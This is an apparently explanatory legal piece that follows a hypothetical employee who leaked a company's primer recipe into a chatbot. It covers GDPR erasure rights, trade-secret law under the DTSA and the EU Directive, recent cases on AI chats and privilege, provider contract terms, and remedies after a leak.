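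In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that whether information is personal data would depend on the organisation receiving it. Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules* explains that information would not be personal data for an organisation if identifying the person was illegal or took disproportionate effort. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that a draft circulated among member states in February 2026 dropped the new definition. The 21 May version also omitted it, and the GDPR changes were still before the Council in June, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

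### What can Dana have erased?

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data, for example after they withdraw consent or when the organisation no longer needs it. Exceptions include data needed in a legal claim. If Dana were in the EU, her right would depend on which copy she asked about.

| Copy | Can Dana demand erasure? |
|---|---|
| Chat stored under her account | Yes, unless an exception applies |
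| Chat stored under a code, with a list of names | Yes, from the provider that has the list |
| Chat with no remaining link to her account | Only if she is still identifiable and helps the provider find it |
| Contractor's copy without the list | Possibly not |
| Model that contains no personal data | No |
| Her colleagues' chats about the primer | No, except for anything they say about her |

Under Article 11, a provider that can't tell which record is Dana's generally doesn't have to act on her request unless she supplies information that identifies it. She could send the draft from her laptop, but that would mean proving she wrote the message she wants to disown. Garrigues, a law firm, points out that a recipient like the contractor may be unable to answer an erasure request.

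Halden has no right of erasure under the GDPR. It could ask Dana to request erasure, but even if her request succeeded, the recipe would remain in twenty other chats.

### Does typing a secret into a chatbot forfeit it?

In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a ChatGPT user's claims in *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, the first US ruling on this question. Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, had developed what she called "protocols and frameworks" for AI systems in conversations with ChatGPT, and she accused OpenAI of turning them into products, including its Deep Research agent.

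The court found that Trinidad hadn't described any reasonable measures to keep the frameworks secret. She had given them to OpenAI, which owed her no duty of confidence, and under a 1984 Supreme Court decision such a disclosure ends the owner's right. She argued that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output. The court answered that owning information doesn't make it secret. She also argued that the terms were unfair and her consent invalid, but the court held that this made no difference to whether she had kept her ideas secret.

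IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) concludes that sharing a secret with a public chatbot without safeguards is legally equivalent to making it public. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) reads the early cases more narrowly, arguing that the result depends on the platform's terms and controls and that a person who extracts information without authorisation may still be liable.

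The narrower reading fits the ruling better. Trinidad sued the company she had given her information to, so the court didn't have to decide whether she could have sued someone who stole her chats from the company. Her case was also unusually weak, since she had cited her own online publications as proof of ownership.

Halden's position is different because Dana broke its rules by disclosing the recipe. The DTSA requires the *owner* to have taken reasonable measures, and Halden can point to its ban on pasting such information into outside software. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a case in which a federal appeals court let a claim proceed because the company had made its employees sign confidentiality agreements. The court said that what counts as reasonable depends on the secret and its context.

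According to National Law Review, courts judge a company's protective measures as they were when the alleged misappropriation occurred, so a ban adopted after the leak doesn't help. The other side would also ask why twenty-one engineers ignored the ban, and whether Halden had blocked the website, trained its staff or offered them an approved tool. IPWatchdog considers blanket bans unrealistic because employees get around them.

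Halden would also be unwise to rely on a provider's assurance that models don't store data. Tishler (2026) argues in *Verbatim Recall In LLMs* that the study in which fine-tuned models reproduced novels undermines such assurances as evidence of reasonable measures to protect secrecy.

### A ruling about lawyers, not trade secrets

Commentators often discuss Trinidad's case together with the criminal case of Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud who had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and Heppner's lawyers claimed *attorney-client privilege*, which keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer out of evidence.

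Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner hadn't used it on his lawyers' instructions. The chats also weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. The separate protection for documents prepared for litigation didn't apply either, because Heppner had written the reports on his own initiative.

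Only the point about confidentiality bears on trade secrets. A chat about primer could never be privileged, because nobody in it is seeking legal advice, but it could still contain a trade secret. A court hearing a trade-secret claim could accept Rakoff's reading of the privacy policy without deciding whether Halden's precautions were reasonable.

Rakoff also cited the January 2026 ruling on ChatGPT logs, in which another judge wrote that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily disclosed to the platform. The comparison is imperfect because that ruling concerned de-identified chats under a protective order, while Heppner's documents had his name on them.

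The decision has limits. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) notes that Heppner used the consumer version of Claude. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects the view that using AI automatically waives privilege. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists another case, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which the court protected litigation material prepared with AI.

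### Business terms and de-identified data

A business contract can create the duty of confidence that Trinidad lacked. IPWatchdog says a provider's promise not to disclose customer data or train on it is like a non-disclosure agreement, which courts have long accepted as a reasonable measure. It is unclear whether such a contract is enough by itself. IPWatchdog expects courts to ask who had access to the AI system and whether employees knew what they could enter. An opponent could also point out that a provider keeps some data to detect abuse, even under a strict agreement.

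IPWatchdog warns that an employee who accepts consumer terms on a personal account without permission may let the AI provider train on the employer's information without the employer knowing.

*Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore* (Chavez, 2026) reports that even OpenAI's enterprise contract allows it to use de-identified, aggregated customer data to improve its services. A published OpenAI study sorted 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations by task and job title and compared them with the organisations' financial results. Anthropic excluded transcripts from companies' own software from its early Clio studies, but now analyses a million of them for each of its economic reports. Chavez runs a company that sells privacy software, so he has an interest in alarming businesses, but his distinction is useful because a provider can learn from customers' work even if it doesn't train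 its models on that work.

For Halden, a great deal depends on small words in such a clause. These three versions are invented.

| The provider may use … | What that would allow |
|---|---|
| aggregated data | Counting how many chats concern coatings |
| data that is both de-identified and aggregated | The same, with names removed first |
| data that is de-identified or aggregated | Keeping the whole chat, including the recipe, without the names |

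Aggregated data isn't perfectly safe either, since a summary of twenty colleagues' chats can reveal their project. Halden's lawyers should ask for a clause stating that information stays confidential after the provider removes the names.

### Who has misappropriated the recipe?

A claim under the DTSA requires *misappropriation*, not just a leak. Someone must have acquired the secret through improper means, or disclosed or used it without consent in certain circumstances. Improper means include theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. Liability usually depends on what each person knew or had reason to know.

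| Person | What they did | Probably liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Disclosed a secret that her job required her to keep | Yes |
| A thief | Stole the recipe from the provider's log | Yes, if it is still a trade secret |
| The provider | Trained a model on her chat | Only if it had reason to know that she was breaking a duty, or that the secret had reached it by mistake |
| A competitor's chemist | Asked an ordinary question and received the recipe | No, at least until someone tells the chemist where it came from |

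De-identification may help the provider under trade-secret law. A reviewer who sees "Halden Coatings" and "our new primer" has some reason to suspect a trade secret, but has less reason if a filter has removed the company's name.

Halden can change what the others know by sending them a notice. The DTSA covers people who learn a secret by accident if they find out it is a secret before materially changing their position. A provider that trains on the chat after receiving a notice is therefore worse off than one that had already finished training. It is unclear whether training counts as a material change of position.

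Privacy therefore protects the identity of the person most clearly at fault. Halden may have to find out that Dana sent the chat before it can make a strong case against anyone else. The European Directive lets member states limit the damages that employees owe if they acted without intent. It also protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Dana could have had that defence if she had exposed an illegal hazard in the primer, but she asked how to cure the primer faster.

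### Why a matching answer doesn't prove a claim

Trade-secret law doesn't give Halden a monopoly on its recipe, because both the DTSA and the Directive allow a competitor to discover it independently. They also allow *reverse engineering*, working out how a product was made by examining it. Once the primer is on sale, a competitor can buy a tin and analyse it, and customers will need to know the curing time and temperature, so two of the three numbers will probably stop being secret on launch day.

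The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* notes that once an invention is in public use, competitors may try harder to find a solution they now know is possible. If OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof by themselves, trade-secret law would likewise treat it as independent discovery, even though a rumour prompted the search.

AI could make more secrets discoverable in this way. Neither US nor EU law protects information that people in the field can easily obtain. According to IPWatchdog, no reported decision seems to address whether this includes information that a chatbot can reconstruct from public sources, but courts will probably treat it like information from a reference book. If a model could produce the recipe from textbooks alone, Halden might no longer have a trade secret. Halden would have a better argument that the recipe is still secret if the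 model could only narrow it down to the 300 combinations in the earlier example.

Suppose a chatbot tells a competitor to use 3.2% of the additive and cure the primer for 40 minutes at 80 °C. This answer could match Halden's recipe without coming from Halden's chats. If 3.2% works best, several chemists will probably arrive at it, and a model trained on their publications may too, so the 1-in-300 chance of guessing the combination at random overstates how suspicious the match is. A strange detail that has no effect on the primer, such as a misspelt product code from Halden's laboratory, would be better evidence that the answer came from the chats.

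Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* compares this difficulty with older cases in which outsiders could see signs that a secret had been used. In one, a company that had never been able to make a compact hose released one after receiving another firm's confidential designs. With a language model, even the developers may not know which training text led to an answer. Halden would therefore need the provider's records, but a court can order the provider to hand them over only after finding Halden's complaint plausible.

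Halden also has to define its secret precisely. An appeals court recently rejected claims that described software by what it did rather than how it worked, according to WilmerHale's bulletin for January and February. "A method for curing primer quickly" would probably fail for the same reason, so Halden would have to disclose the three numbers in the lawsuit. EU courts can restrict who sees such evidence, but they must let at least one person from each party see it, along with that party's lawyers. If Halden sued a competitor, someone at that company would learn the recipe but would have a duty not to use it.

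Showing that a secret reached a company doesn't prove that the company took or used it. The AI company xAI sued OpenAI over eight employees who had left xAI for OpenAI. Mealey's *Judge Dismisses xAI's Employee Poaching, Trade Secrets Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the claims in February because they concerned the employees' conduct rather than OpenAI's. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she dismissed a revised version in June, holding that asking a new employee about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft.

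### What people are allowed to remember

The law lets employees take general skills to a new job because companies can't erase what people have learned at work. The Directive protects their use of "experience and skills honestly acquired" in normal work. Under the DTSA, a judge can put conditions on someone's new job only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the person knows. Neither rule allows an employee to use a trade secret just because they remember it.

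Some confidentiality agreements allow more through a *residuals clause*, which lets the recipient use what its employees remember of confidential material they have seen. Suppose Halden sends its recipe to an outside testing laboratory, and a chemist there later works for another paint company. These invented clauses show how the terms can vary.

| Agreement | What the chemist may use |
|---|---|
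| No residuals clause | General skills, but not the recipe |
| "General knowledge and experience" | Lessons about testing fast primers, but not the three numbers |
| "Anything retained in unaided memory", unless memorised on purpose | The three numbers, if the chemist happens to remember them |

The broadest version is more dangerous for Halden than for a software company, because three numbers are much easier to remember than thousands of lines of code.

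The same clause in a chatbot provider's contract could cover an employee who had reviewed Dana's chat. It shouldn't cover the model, since its weights aren't an employee's unaided memory. A vaguer phrase such as "information retained by the recipient" might cover the model, so Halden should insist on a sentence that excludes models and other stored data.

### Remedies after a leak

The remedies section of the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), reproduced by GovInfo, lets a court issue an injunction against actual or threatened misappropriation. Halden would have to show more than a theoretical risk. WilmerHale describes a case from September 2026 in which an electrical contractor accused a former executive of giving its pricing information to a new employer. A lower court had barred the executive and the new employer from working for one of the contractor's customers, and ordered a search of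 their computers, phones and cloud accounts.

The appeals court overturned both orders. The predicted loss of business was speculative, partly because the contractor seemed to lack the capacity to do the work itself. The search had no clear limits and no safeguards for the defendants' own confidential or personal information. A similar search of twenty-one engineers' devices could reveal far more about them than which of them had asked about primer.

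Deleting the model would be a more drastic remedy. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* (2026) cites *FTC v. Everalbum*, in which the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum delete improperly obtained biometric data and the models trained on it. European privacy regulators can also order the deletion of a model trained unlawfully on personal data, according to Opinion 28/2024. Both examples concern data about people, but the article also discusses *Waymo v. Uber*, a trade-secret dispute over self-driving cars, in which the court treated the mixing of secret designs into Uber's engineering work as irreparable harm.

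Halden would struggle to get a general chatbot deleted over one recipe. The same article puts the cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra at about $191 million. If the recipe is worth $2 million, a judge would probably prefer to order that the chats be deleted and that the chatbot be blocked from revealing the recipe. In exceptional circumstances, the DTSA also allows a court to let use of the recipe continue in return for a royalty.

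A court can award damages for Halden's loss and for any further profit the wrongdoer made. Suppose Halden loses $2 million and a competitor that stole the recipe gains another $1 million not already counted in that loss. The basic award would be $3 million. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court could also award up to twice that amount in extra damages, bringing the total to as much as $9 million.

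Halden has to tie the damages it claims to the specific secrets that were taken. WilmerHale's bulletin for January and February describes a company that presented a single damages figure for all its alleged secrets. The jury found that only four had been misappropriated, and an appeals court held that the award had no reasonable basis. If Halden claimed for ten recipes and proved the theft of one, it would need a separate figure for that recipe.

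Under the DTSA, Halden has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it. EU countries can allow up to six years. But a company may never learn that a chatbot gave its recipe to a competitor, particularly if the competitor doesn't know where the answer came from.

Once a secret is widely known, a court can usually offer only money. It can order a thief to stop using the recipe and pay, but it can't make the recipe secret again, and other paint manufacturers who innocently learned the three numbers from a public source are free to use them. Dana's rights under the GDPR, by contrast, don't end when her chat becomes public. She could still ask a website to take down the copy with her name on it, even after every competitor had read the recipe.
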